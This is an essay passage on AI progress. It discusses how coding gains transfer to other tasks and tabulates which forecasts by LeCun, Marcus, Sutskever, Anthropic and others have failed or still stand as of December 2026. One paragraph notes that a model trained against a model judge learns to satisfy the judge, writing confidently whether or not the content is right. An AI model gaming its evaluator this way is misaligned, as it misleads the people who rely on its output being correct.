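Some evidence suggests that gains in coding transfer unevenly to other tasks. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), models that had made large gains in coding still failed at reading analogue clocks, and AI helped less with work that needs judgement. Stanford HAI calls this unevenness "jagged intelligence". Models also designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, although programming and evaluation design draw on much of the same knowledge.

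The best way to measure transfer is to train a model on one kind of task and test it on others. Huan and colleagues did this with mathematics, another field where answers are easy to check, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They compared more than 20 open models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had gained little elsewhere. They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, once with RL and once by having it imitate worked solutions. The RL version also improved on other kinds of tasks, while the imitation version often got worse at tasks that needed no reasoning. The model is small by frontier standards, and the other tests also had answers that could be marked, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains would carry over to strategy or management. But it does show that gains from RL can extend beyond the subject of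 the training.

Some gains in programming have gone beyond what tests reward. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR's maintainers saw improvement mostly in code quality, which SWE-bench's tests don't measure. Anthropic may have trained for quality separately, for example by having another model judge the code. That method could extend RL to essays or business plans, and Cognition already uses a model to judge parts of FrontierCode. Its weakness is that the model being trained learns to satisfy the judge, so if the judge rewards confident writing, the model will write confidently whether or not the content is right.

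Coding ability also affects other fields without any transfer of skill. Much office work consists of steps that a program could do, such as reconciling two sets of accounts, and an agent that codes well can write that program. The reply about verification applies to the work that a program can't do.

### Which predictions could have failed

A prediction is informative only if some result would have shown it to be wrong. The table shows whether each side's predictions meet that test, as of December 2026.

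| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: no model trained on text will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Failed by 2023 |
| LeCun, 2023: accumulating errors make long answers almost always wrong | Failed for agents that can check their work |
| Readers of the Orion reports, 2024: progress in general is about to slow | Failed over the following year |
| Sutskever, 2024: gains from bigger pretraining runs have levelled off | Fits OpenAI's loss figures at the time, but they improved again in 2026 |
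| Sutton, 2025: language models do not learn from experience after training | Stands, apart from notes and retraining |
| Marcus, 2022: in 2029, AI will not reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines from a plain description | Open |
| The argument for very fast progress: eight-hour tasks by mid-2025 | About half a year late |
| Anthropic, March 2025: AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027 | Not met so far |

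The sceptics' failed predictions were specific. LeCun, for example, named a particular thing that models would not do, and they soon did it. That is a fair reason to discount his next prediction of the same kind, but he deserves credit for making claims that could be proved wrong. The broader claims that current models lack "something important" or do not really understand cannot be proved wrong, because a sceptic can attribute any success to training data and treat any mistake as confirmation.

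LeCun's argument about the physical world could be tested, though coding scores can't settle it. He often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. If a system built mainly on a language model learned a new physical skill that quickly, he would be wrong.

Optimists have the same problem with vague wording. A 2025 comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of moving his deadline. The commenter wrote that in August 2023 Amodei had forecast something like AGI within two to three years, and that 20 months later it was still two to three years away. The commenter also recalled that Elon Musk had promised fully self-driving cars within about a year almost every year since 2015. But Amodei's 2023 forecast was that a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in a conversation of an hour or so. He was arguably right by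 that standard, though wrong by the commenter's.

Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 is more specific. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make it measurable, and Greenblatt explained there why he was sceptical. A few months remain, but the models METR examined at Anthropic that autumn were still far short of the forecast, though they were improving quickly on well-defined tasks.

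Long-range sceptical forecasts depend just as much on definitions. The same commenter cites a survey in which the median expert gave even odds that AI would automate all human jobs by 2116, and another in which the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predictions, gave even odds of AGI by 2081. The 35-year gap may be partly due to the questions, since automating every job is a stricter standard. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* does commit to a date, but it supports its forecast by calling the step from GPT-4 to o3-mini moderate. Whether that step was moderate depends on the measure, since METR's task length rose about elevenfold between GPT-4 and o1, which came out two months before o3-mini.

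Marcus has accepted a more demanding test than most people on either side. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not manage at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges will decide the result. The tasks include writing the 10,000-line program, following the plot of a new film, writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel, so Brundage would still lose if AI mastered only programming.
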